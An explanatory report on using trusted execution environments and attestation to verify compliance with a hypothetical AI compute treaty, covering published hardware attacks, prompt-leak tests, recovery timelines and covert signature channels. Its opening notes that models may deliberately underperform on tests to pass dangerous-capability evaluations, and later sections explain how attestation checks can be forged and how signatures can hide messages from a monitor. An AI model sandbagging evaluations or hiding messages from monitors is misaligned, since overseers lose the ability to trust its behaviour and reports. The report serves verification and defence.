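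A signature cannot establish that a model is safe. A model that gives toxic answers to 0.6 per cent of prompts would still give none in a 500-prompt test about once in 20 attempts. At a million requests a day, it would give 6,000 toxic answers daily, assuming customers' requests resemble the test prompts. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately do badly when tested, which would let them pass a test for a dangerous ability. The hash would confirm that the company served the same weights it had tested, but such a model would behave differently after the test.

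The surrounding software raises the same difficulty. In November 2026 an intruder broke into NEAR AI, a company that sells private AI services based on TEEs, through a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have watched users' requests on the affected server for one day, including those in confidential mode. As with any flaw in an approved program, the launch measurement would not have changed. A measurement also records settings accurately even when they are mistaken. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes security tests in which a misconfiguration had left supposedly simulated environments connected to the real internet.

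### Written promises

Despite these gaps, attestation may still be worth the trouble for the inspector, because a company's signed promise can fail badly. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a large experiment that showed this. The security company Dragos tested "zero data retention", a commitment many companies that run AI models make not to store a customer's prompts.

Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working passwords or keys to empty accounts. Nobody could learn these secrets except by reading the prompt, so whenever someone used one, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked.

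Attackers had been stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest case, the thief took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before they reached any model, which suggests the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. Other leaks did not involve a break-in. A Chinese AI developer, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those that customers had marked for no retention or no data collection. One gateway quietly forwarded some of its customers' traffic to a marketplace where sellers were recording requests.

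*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore's comment that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the gateway had dropped three providers and withdrawn the no-retention label from 125 of its listings, some as a precaution. OpenRouter plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously and to trace where requests actually go. It no longer relies on the promise alone and will restore a label only after validation.

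Attestation would have prevented some of these leaks. If the encrypted connection had ended inside a TEE, a thief copying traffic as it entered the provider's network would have got only encrypted data. Anyone who read a measured program's source code would also have noticed if it stored or forwarded prompts. But Miller (2026), citing a post on X, writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. OpenRouter itself had not named the providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller adds that TEE providers handle at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, so even one of three would be more than their share. However, three is a tiny sample, and OpenRouter has not explained what each provider did wrong.

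Planted secrets expose only people who use them. A criminal will try a stolen key within hours, but an intelligence service that reads the same prompt may never use the key.

### Resident evaluators

People can also watch from inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

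Unlike a TEE, evaluators like these can notice that a test environment has the wrong settings, ask an engineer why a result is missing, or request an unplanned experiment. Their judgment is a far better guide than any signature to whether a model is safe. However, outsiders have to rely on the evaluators' honesty and skill, and the evaluators need some way of knowing that the model they study is the one the company serves, since six people cannot check the weights on 10,000 accelerators by hand.

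The company would be very unlikely to let officials of a rival state read its internal messages or move freely around its engineers' offices. It might accept a narrower arrangement in which the hardware hides the weights from the inspector's staff, but they can change the test questions every month and watch the engineers set up each test.

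## How the hardware has been broken, and how to recover

Certified tests, signed statements and registers of chip numbers all require that nobody outside a TEE can change what runs in it, and that only the chip can sign with its key. Researchers broke both conditions several times between October 2025 and November 2026, in some cases on fully updated machines. For the inspector, the attacks differ mainly in the access they need. Some need only a program on the same machine, others need control of the software that runs the machine, and a few need someone to spend several minutes at an open server. The company that operates the 10,000 accelerators she inspects already has all of this access.

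### Software on the same machine

A cloud customer can try to spy on other customers using the same server. The hardware stops him from reading their memory directly, but he shares parts of the processor with them, and a program's effects on those parts can reveal what it is doing. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel.

The toy key exchange described earlier shows how a timing attack works. The client had to raise a number to the secret power 6, which is 110 in binary. A common method takes the binary digits from left to right. For each digit, the program squares its running result, and if the digit is 1, it also does a multiplication. The first two steps therefore take longer than the third, and anyone who can time them can work out 110 without seeing the secret itself.

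Careful programmers avoid this by writing code that takes the same steps whatever the secret is. Some attacks work only on code that lacks this precaution. AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack* discusses a leak through the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next and fetches them early. According to AMD, a program may leak secrets this way if its decisions or pattern of memory use depend on them.

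Other leaks are the vendor's fault. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports four flaws that let a hypervisor or a protected virtual machine read the confidential memory of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates protected machines from each other.

The company has more to fear from side channels than the inspector does. No strangers rent space at her site, and the company has better ways to cheat than spying on neighbouring programs. But a monitoring program she runs in a protected machine on the company's servers might be able to read model weights on the same server. The company could reasonably insist that her software run on servers that hold nothing valuable.

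### Control of the host

The company also controls the hypervisor and the firmware that starts each server. Intel and AMD say their designs withstand an operator with this much control, so a successful attack here defeats a protection they claim to provide.

When an AMD server starts up, a separate security processor fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the routes that data take inside the chip, and AMD treats that firmware as untrusted because the operator can replace it. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious firmware could misdirect the security processor's entries so that they never reached the table. The server started as usual, but with incomplete protections. The host could then read and change a protected machine's memory and obtain signed attestation reports containing a false measurement.

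AMD repaired the flaw. In November 2026 a team at the same university, ETH Zurich, published *Mior* (2026), which leaves the table incomplete by a different route. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team read and wrote a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the chip signed reports that described the harmless one. They ran the attack on one recent processor and think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable. An attack called RMPocalypse had corrupted the same table in October 2025, so Mior was the third attack on it in about 13 months. The earlier repairs evidently closed particular routes to the table and left others open.

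With an attack like this, the company could train a forbidden model on a server while a genuine chip certifies that the server is running the approved one. It would not have to steal a key, relay a report from another machine or open the server's case. AMD rated Fabricked's severity at only 5.9 out of 10. Such scores are lower when an attack requires administrator privileges, which outsiders struggle to get but the company already has on its own servers.

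AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes StackWarp, a flaw that could let a hostile host corrupt the pointer a protected program uses to find its working data. The most serious of the five flaws reported in the TDX assessment affected virtual machines that can move between servers while running. During the move, such a machine could become open to debugging, which gave the host full control of it.

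An attacker who controls the host can also get much more out of side channels, because they can interrupt the protected machine at a chosen moment. *SKYFALL*, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google also made public in November, exploits data that a protected machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had altered to pause while the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could reach the same point by stepping through the program.

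### Losing the secret under all the other secrets

A worse failure affects the signing key. AMD's chips derive this key from the firmware version and a built-in secret, which they hash repeatedly. Version numbers go up to 255, so in simplified form, version 10 of the firmware receives the secret hashed 245 times, and version 9 receives it hashed 246 times. Someone who steals the value for version 9 can hash it once more to get the value for version 8, but cannot get the value for version 10, because nobody can run the hash function backwards.

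The scheme fails if someone obtains the original secret, because the value for every version can be computed from it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) describe how they used software alone to extract the secret from AMD's EPYC 7003 series, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version. They call this part of their attack BadFuse.

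AMD replied that one of its experts "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack builds on another exploit, which uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. This answer is inadequate because updated chips can return to their old firmware. Shen and Qin point out that the first program these chips run is permanent and does not prevent a rollback, so the operator of an updated server can go back to the vulnerable firmware and take the secret. The inspector should not rely on this generation of chips, whatever firmware version their reports show.

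### TEE.fail and the memory bus

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik LLC disclosed the TEE.fail attack. The attacker places an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot to observe the data passing between the memory and the processor. The attacker also needs control of the host's software.

The TEE.fail team built its equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and suppliers of TEE-based services often argued that only a well-funded laboratory could attempt this kind of attack. The equipment worked on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. The team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and AMD's Zen 5 processors, and Intel also lists its fourth-generation and Xeon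 6 processors as affected.

The interposer sees only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always look the same until the encryption key changes. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and the encrypted versions are 7314 and 2260. An eavesdropper who sees 7314 twice knows that the answer was the same both times. If he learns that 7314 means "yes", he can read every later answer at that address until the key changes, without breaking the encryption.

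A signing program works through a secret number a few bits at a time, fetching stored values as it goes. The researchers recognised the encrypted values that Intel's program fetched and worked out the secret from a single signature. Writing code that always takes the same steps does not prevent this, because the encrypted values are still recognisable.

The researchers extracted a key that sits near the top of Intel's attestation system. It belongs to the Intel-signed program that certifies the keys for signing both SGX and TDX reports, and they took it from a machine that Intel's own checks rated "UpToDate", or fully trusted. With it they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on a computer with no protection. On the AMD machine, they took a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD's newest defence against such attacks was switched on. That defence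 hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still capture it on the bus.

NVIDIA's protection depends on the processor's report, so it failed too, although nobody attacked a GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged that report and attached a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. This let them run AI programs without TEE protection and still pass NVIDIA's confidential computing check. The company at the inspector's site could do the same by keeping a few properly configured GPUs in another room to produce authentic reports.

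### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Two similar attacks on servers with older DDR4 memory appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, read memory traffic without changing it, and extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, made two memory addresses point to the same location, so the attacker could read and change protected data. Researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025) see the attacks as complementary, since WireTap mainly breaks secrecy and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000.

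TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, a newer type of memory. Battering RAM's method does not work on DDR5 because DDR5 sends commands in a different format. For almost a year, no attack that changed data worked on DDR5.

DDRop ended that in September 2026. It makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads the old contents as if they were new. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted server memory to a locked notebook with no dates or page numbers, whose owner can tell that an entry is in the right code but not that it is the latest one. Security engineers call the missing guarantee freshness. On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop to give a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, even with Intel's optional, stronger integrity protection. The parts cost $159. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential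 Computing* (2026) explains that earlier listening devices had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. That makes a faster memory bus, one of the defences against WireTap that SecurityWeek lists, look less promising.

Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by encrypting data differently at every write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel deliberately gave up that variation so that its server chips could protect up to a terabyte. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the encryption on existing chips with an update. *TEE Anchor* adds that Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because it was slow, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

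| Disclosed | Attack | Access needed | What failed | Can it be patched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | WireTap | Physical, DDR4 | Secrecy of Intel SGX keys | No |
| October 2025 | Battering RAM | Physical, DDR4 | Integrity of protected memory | No, though newer Intel chips have an integrity mode that helps |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | Physical, DDR5 | Secrecy of keys on Intel and AMD, including Intel attestation keys | No |
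| January 2026 | StackWarp | Control of the host | Integrity of a running AMD protected machine | Yes, since July 2025 |
| February 2026 | TDX migration flaw | Control of the host | The ban on debugging a protected machine | Yes, since late 2025 |
| April 2026 | Fabricked | Control of the host | AMD's memory-ownership table and its reports | Yes, since late 2025 |
| May 2026 | BadFuse | Control of the host | The secret behind an AMD 7003 chip's signing keys | AMD plans no action |
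| September 2026 | DDRop | Physical, DDR5 | Freshness of memory, and Intel TDX reports | Current memory encryption cannot supply the missing guarantee |
| November 2026 | Skyfall | Control of the host | Secrecy of an AMD protected machine's saved state | Yes, with some updates due in November |
| November 2026 | Mior | Control of the host, plus a device such as a graphics card | AMD's memory-ownership table and its reports | Yes, with some updates due in December |

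### Is a physical attack the vendor's problem?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel took the same view of WireTap and Battering RAM and declined to list them in the public catalogue of flaws. A server with every available update and no listed flaws can therefore still be open to these attacks.

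This position is reasonable against an outside intruder, because someone who breaks in over the network or rents a virtual machine would still have to get past guards and locked cages to touch the memory modules.

Customers who buy confidential computing so that they need not trust a cloud operator's staff still have to trust them. The operator itself probably would not attach interposers to its customers' servers, because it has a reputation to lose, but its employees might. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that an attacker needs physical access only once, briefly, and can do the rest through software. They mention rogue technicians and contractors, and devices planted while the equipment is in transit.

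The position leaves the inspector with almost no protection against a company that hides its own conduct, because the company can open a server at any time.

A state can easily afford $159 of parts. It can order a cloud company to let the state's engineers in, a possibility the DDRop paper also mentions, and it can tamper with equipment before delivery.

A chip maker may fix a flaw that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that requires physical access and "falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model", but AMD released updates for it anyway. AMD probably treated this flaw differently from TEE.fail because it could repair this one in firmware, while TEE.fail would require new circuits. An inspector negotiating with a chip maker should therefore ask which physical attacks it can fix, as well as which ones it promises to fix.

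### One stolen key

If the company compromises one of its 1,250 servers, it can falsify that server's reports about its eight accelerators. Those eight would need about four years to reach the proposed treaty's threshold.

A stolen attestation key is far more useful to the company, which can use it to sign any measurement on any computer, even one with no security features. The chip it came from keeps running normally, so the inspector has nothing to find. If she accepts every report that traces back to Intel's root key, the company could use one stolen key to sign reports for all 1,250 servers, and the site could reach the threshold in 28 hours.

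Her register of chip numbers limits the damage, because a single stolen key would produce 1,250 reports with the same number. To cheat throughout the site, the company would have to steal a key from every server. At WireTap's 45 minutes per key, this would take one team about 39 days of non-stop work, or ten teams about four days. These estimates are rough, because WireTap attacked older machines and its figure may leave out preparation. Still, the register turns one quick theft into a large operation, and someone involved might reveal it or her staff might notice the opened servers.

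Sharing a secret between machines removes that benefit. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network worth about $57 million, in which every computer held the same master key inside an SGX enclave. By extracting the key from one computer, they could read the whole network's confidential data. If the two governments ever encrypt the approved models, they should give each server its own key.

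### Repairing a flaw

The first step in recovery is an update. AMD usually sends repaired firmware to the companies that build servers, which pass it on to their customers. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), gives the lowest firmware version that a report should show, which is 28 for the EPYC 9004 series. A verifier can set her policy to reject anything lower. Some updates change the microcode, the built-in instructions that control how the processor carries out each operation. AMD fixed a microcode flaw in February 2025, after Google's researchers found a way to load malicious microcode, and a protected machine could confirm the repair from its own attestation report.

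Intel calls its recovery process TCB (trusted computing base) Recovery. It delivered fixes for the five TDX flaws between September and December 2025 and planned to publish the flaws on 10 February 2026. It would then start the recovery process, which lets relying parties check whether a machine has the latest updates and decide whether to trust it again.

An update does not protect secrets that have already leaked. After installing it, the company has to restart each server so that the hardware measures the software again, and the inspector has to send a new nonce and check a new report. Both sides must then replace every key that the server held. AMD's repeated hashing helps, because a signing key stolen under version 9 cannot be used to sign as version 10. This protection does not extend to the 7003 series, and it does not stop an attacker whose interposer is still attached, since he can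 take the new key.

The chip maker can also revoke a key by publishing a notice that verifiers should no longer accept it. This works well when someone finds a stolen key on the internet, but after an undetected theft nobody knows which key to revoke. The chip maker could revoke every key of a vulnerable generation, but this would lock out all the honest customers who use those chips, so it is unlikely to do this for one arms agreement. The inspector can be stricter by accepting only the chips in her register and removing any chip whose server she finds open or cannot account for.

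### From discovery to restored assurance

Vendors normally keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready, which protects most customers but leaves the inspector unaware of the flaw. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025. AMD released repaired firmware for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December. It published the flaw on 14 April 2026, so for about eight months only a small number of people knew that AMD's reports could be forged.

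Suppose a similar flaw affects the inspector's site on roughly the same schedule, and the company can update 50 servers a day.

| Day | What happens | What the inspector can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers privately tell the chip maker about the flaw | She trusts every report, but the company could be forging them |
| 105 | The chip maker sends repaired firmware to server makers | Unchanged, because nobody has told her |
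| 240 | The chip maker publishes the flaw and the lowest safe version | No server with the old firmware |
| 241 to 265 | The company updates 50 servers a day while her staff watch the restarts, match each chip to the register and check new reports | 50 more servers each day |
| 266 | She rejects all reports from the old firmware, and both sides finish replacing keys | Every server's current report |
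| 300 | She finishes reviewing the records from days 0 to 265 | Whatever part of those records other evidence supports |

The period when the flaw is secret is the most dangerous. If the company discovered the flaw independently on day 0, it could do about 200 times the threshold amount of forbidden computation by day 240. If it learned of the flaw only from the public announcement, it could do about 11 times the threshold amount on servers that were waiting for an update. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI now finds software flaws fast, which is making these periods riskier.

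The agreement can shorten both periods. It could require the company to install every firmware release within 30 days, whether or not the chip maker has explained what the release is for. In the example, the company would then have finished by day 135, more than three months before the flaw became public, if the server makers had passed the update on at once. The agreement should also state what happens to servers that have lost their assurance. If they all had to stop on day 240 until each was updated, the company would lose the equivalent of about 13 days of the whole site's output. The company would object, and the inspector might agree to let the servers run if her own staff could guard them until the update.

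### Reports signed before the discovery

On day 240 the inspector has eight months of reports. Their signatures are still valid, but she can't tell from the reports alone whether the company forged them.

The verifier should at least be able to rule out new forgeries with old dates. If she saved every report when it arrived, along with the time and the nonce she had sent, the company cannot later add a more favorable one to her records. A transparency log would give the same protection for reports that the company published itself. Without such a record, someone who steals a signing key in November can use it to forge evidence about October.

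How far an old report can be trusted depends on when the flaw appeared and who could have known about it. If the flaw was introduced in a particular firmware release, reports from earlier firmware are unaffected. A flaw in the chip's design has been there from the start, but a report from before its discovery is probably still genuine, because few people are likely to have found the flaw earlier. A rival state would be unwise to rely on that if the company's government employs skilled researchers. Reports received from unrepaired servers after the flaw was published have almost no value as evidence.

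The fairest treatment is to mark all the doubtful reports as unconfirmed. The inspector should not call them violations, because an honest company would have the same files, and punishing the company for the chip maker's mistake would give it a reason to hide the next flaw. She can look for other evidence, for instance by checking electricity records or having some of the declared work repeated. The agreement should require the company to keep the records needed for these checks for at least a year, because Fabricked alone would have used up eight months.

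### When there is no update

TEE.fail has no equivalent of day 105, because even after the inspector restarts every server and checks new reports, an interposer could compromise them all again the same afternoon. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors that are known to be in physically secure places. At a site the company owns, this means keeping the servers in locked rooms that neither side can enter alone, or sealing the cases so that the inspector's staff can see if anyone has opened them. Someone also has to inspect the memory modules before the rooms are locked or the cases sealed, because an interposer could already be installed when a server arrives.

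## Choosing hardware that rival states can both accept

Locked rooms and sealed cases protect a server from people in the building, but not from the people who designed and made its chips. The inspector has so far had to treat those people as neutral, which her government may refuse to do. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on chip makers based in one country.

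### What a chip maker could forge

Someone who controls a chip maker's root key can certify a key pair he made on a laptop, and the inspector's software will accept whatever he signs with that pair. He doesn't need a genuine chip, whereas an attacker who uses TEE.fail has to steal a key from one.

Her register of chip numbers gives less protection against the holder of the root key. A thief with one stolen key has to use the same chip number for all 1,250 servers, which she would notice, but the holder of the root key can issue 1,250 new certificates with exactly the numbers in her register. She could catch this by also recording each chip's public key when she visits, because a newly created key would not match her record. But AMD's chips get a new signing key with every firmware version, so her staff would have to record all the keys again after each update.

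Even this precaution fails if the maker kept a copy of each chip's secret, because the maker can then work out the genuine signing key. One possible remedy is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives the secret from tiny accidental differences between chips, so nobody at the factory has to choose it. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the technique's security and feasibility still need research.

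No public evidence suggests that a chip maker has ever forged a report, and one caught doing so would lose many customers. But a secret order from its own government might leave a chip maker little choice.

### Changes hidden in the silicon

A dishonest maker could also alter the chip without touching the keys. A designer might add a circuit that switches off memory isolation when the chip receives a particular value, or someone at the factory might add it without the designer's knowledge.

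Very small changes are enough to compromise a chip. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed how to weaken a random-number generator based on Intel's design by changing only the impurities that give a few transistors their electrical properties. The wiring stayed the same, so an ordinary visual inspection would not reveal the change, and the generator's output still passed standard randomness tests. Someone who knew about the change could guess a key in about four billion tries, which takes a computer very little time.

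An inspector can check software by compiling the published source code and comparing hashes, but to check a chip, a laboratory has to strip it down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design files. Puschner and colleagues tried this on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), after another team had made 40 small changes to the design files. They found 37 of the changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features.

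That is a good result, but it won't carry over easily to the inspector's site. Chip makers rarely hand over their design files. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its features are much finer than those of any chip in the test. The examination also destroys the chip, so the inspector can't examine the one she will rely on.

### The dispute over the H20

China raised these fears publicly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a less powerful GPU that NVIDIA designed to comply with American export rules. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that NVIDIA could already track its chips and disable them remotely. The English text of the announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor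 Risks* (2025) contains no technical evidence.

It does mention American lawmakers, who had introduced the Chip Security Act in May to make exported AI chips report their location. A week before the summons, the US government's AI Action Plan had also recommended exploring location features. Geopolitechs considers these plans the regulator's main reason for acting.

NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published by the company, argues that a hidden control in a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it is not evidence about whether the H20 has one, because a company that had built one would issue the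 same denial, and NVIDIA has published too little of the chip's design for Chinese engineers to check.

China acted against foreign AI chips without waiting for proof. In August 2025 the authorities discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chips, especially for government or security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers* cites a Reuters report that state-funded sites must use only Chinese chips and may have to remove foreign ones. In January 2026 China was preparing to let private companies buy the more powerful H200, but government agencies, the military, state-owned firms and critical infrastructure remained barred, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

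China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this was due to fear of backdoors. American officials would probably act the same way. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that the US government "would not rely on chips from China".

### Asking a chip where it is

The United States has since moved closer to requiring location checks. Legis1 reports that the Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 and would give the Commerce Department 180 days to put the bill's main requirements in place. Companies could comply through inspections of their facilities, written declarations, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The American semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "new, untested,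 and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could meet the requirements.

In July, Senate leaders planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others restricting exports to China. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to all three on 3 December. The location rules were not yet law, but Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, expected the text of the defence bill within days. NVIDIA had already acted on its own. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States will have to run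 NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of its products for American government audits.

The most direct location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places narrows the area down. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) says developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

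The timing check can show that a chip is near a server but never that it is far from one, because a chip can always reply late. It also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, since anyone with a copy can answer from near the server while the chip is somewhere else. The check is also too coarse for the inspector, who wants to know whether a reply came from rack 14 or from another building 150 metres away. That distance adds one microsecond to the round trip, which is less time than the chip needs to compute a signature.

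Reporting a chip's location is much less intrusive than switching the chip off, but the two functions are easy to combine. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that reliable location reports could let authorities deactivate chips found in countries under export controls. They also see a benefit for buyers, because a government that knows where chips are has less reason to restrict sales to third countries. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one government disable their chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that attackers could exploit the location feature itself.

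The Chinese regulator therefore had reason to worry about future chips, whatever the truth about the H20. The inspector's requests will arouse the same suspicion, because a circuit that signs reports for her looks much like one that would let her spy. The company can accept the circuit only if its engineers can work out what it does.

### Sensors on a rival's territory

Arms-control engineers faced this problem in the 1970s with much simpler equipment. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, each superpower wanted to place seismic sensors in the other's territory. The monitoring state feared that the host would alter the readings to hide an explosion, while the host feared that the sensors would transmit more than seismic readings. Encrypting everything would have reassured the monitoring state, but the host could not have read the messages leaving its territory.

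Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a scheme that meets both sides' needs. The sensor transforms each reading with its private key. Both states hold the matching public key, so the host can read every message before passing it on but cannot forge one.

A toy version uses the public numbers 3 and 33 and the private number 7. To send the reading 4, the sensor raises it to the power 7, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 16. The host cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. To replace the reading with 5, the host would have to find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to do that without the private key. The host could still send a random number, so each genuine message also contains details such as a date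 and serial number, which a random number would almost certainly not reproduce.

The scheme depends on the key staying inside the sensor, so the sensor needs a casing that destroys the key if anyone opens it. The scheme also exposes the host to false accusations. If the monitoring state built the sensor and kept a copy of the key, it could forge the record of an explosion, and other countries could not tell who was lying. Simmons's *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988) proposes having several parties authenticate the same data, so that none could forge a record alone.

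The company could ask for the same right as the host. If the inspector runs a monitoring program on the company's servers, the program should send signed reports to her in readable form, through a machine where the company can check each report before it leaves.

### Messages hidden in signatures

Reading every message a sensor sends may not be enough to prevent leaks. In the late 1970s, American planners considered moving missiles among a larger number of silos so that an attacker would not know which ones to hit. Soviet sensors would have confirmed how many silos were occupied without revealing which. Simmons realised that the signature on a sensor's message might reveal whether a particular silo was occupied. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos, since 2^10 is 1,024.

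*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984) describes how two prisoners could plan an escape in letters that their warden reads. The letters are innocent, but their signatures carry a hidden message through what the paper calls a subliminal channel. This works because many kinds of signature need a fresh random number each time, and nobody but the signer can tell whether it was chosen at random.

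In a simplified version of one common kind, the signer combines a random number, a private key of 7 and a public value of 5 by this rule:

`signature = random number + (private key × public value), remainder after dividing by 23`

To send the secret message 12, the signer uses 12 as the random number. Adding 35 gives 47, and dividing by 23 leaves a remainder of 1, which is the signature. An accomplice who knows the private key subtracts 35 from 1 to get −34, then adds 23 twice to recover 12. The warden sees a valid signature of 1. The signer can still send a short message to an accomplice without the key by trying new random numbers until the last ten bits of the signature match the message, which takes about 1,000 tries.

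Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all sign attestation reports with a method that uses a random number at least 256 bits long. If a chip's maker kept a copy of its signing key, each report could secretly carry 32 bytes to the maker in that number. Leaking a 1,000-gigabyte model this way would take about 31 billion reports. But if the model is stored in encrypted form, its decryption key is usually 32 bytes or less and would fit in a single report.

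Some signature schemes prevent this by allowing only one valid signature for each message. In the toy version of Simmons's own scheme, for example, the only valid form of the reading 4 is 16. The company should insist on a scheme of this kind for any device the inspector's side supplies. The agreement should also fix the contents of every other field and when reports are sent, since a device could hide data in those too.

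### Old processors for warhead inspections

Simmons's scheme protects the messages but assumes that the sensor's data are genuine. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser looked for hardware that both sides could trust. Inspectors can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the detailed measurements would reveal how the host builds its weapons. The usual proposal is a sealed instrument that takes the measurement and shows only whether the object passed. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged the instrument to pass anything, and the host fears that it secretly stores the data.

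In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II home computer. The chip's designers were not thinking about warhead inspections in the 2020s, so it is very unlikely to contain a hidden feature meant to subvert them. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, and enthusiasts have traced its whole circuit from photographs. The two sides could buy a batch and take some apart to inspect them.

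An old design protects the two states only if the chips themselves are old. A state could make a modern copy with extra circuits inside and put it on the second-hand market, so both sides would still have to examine samples. Genuine chips will also become scarcer and less reliable.

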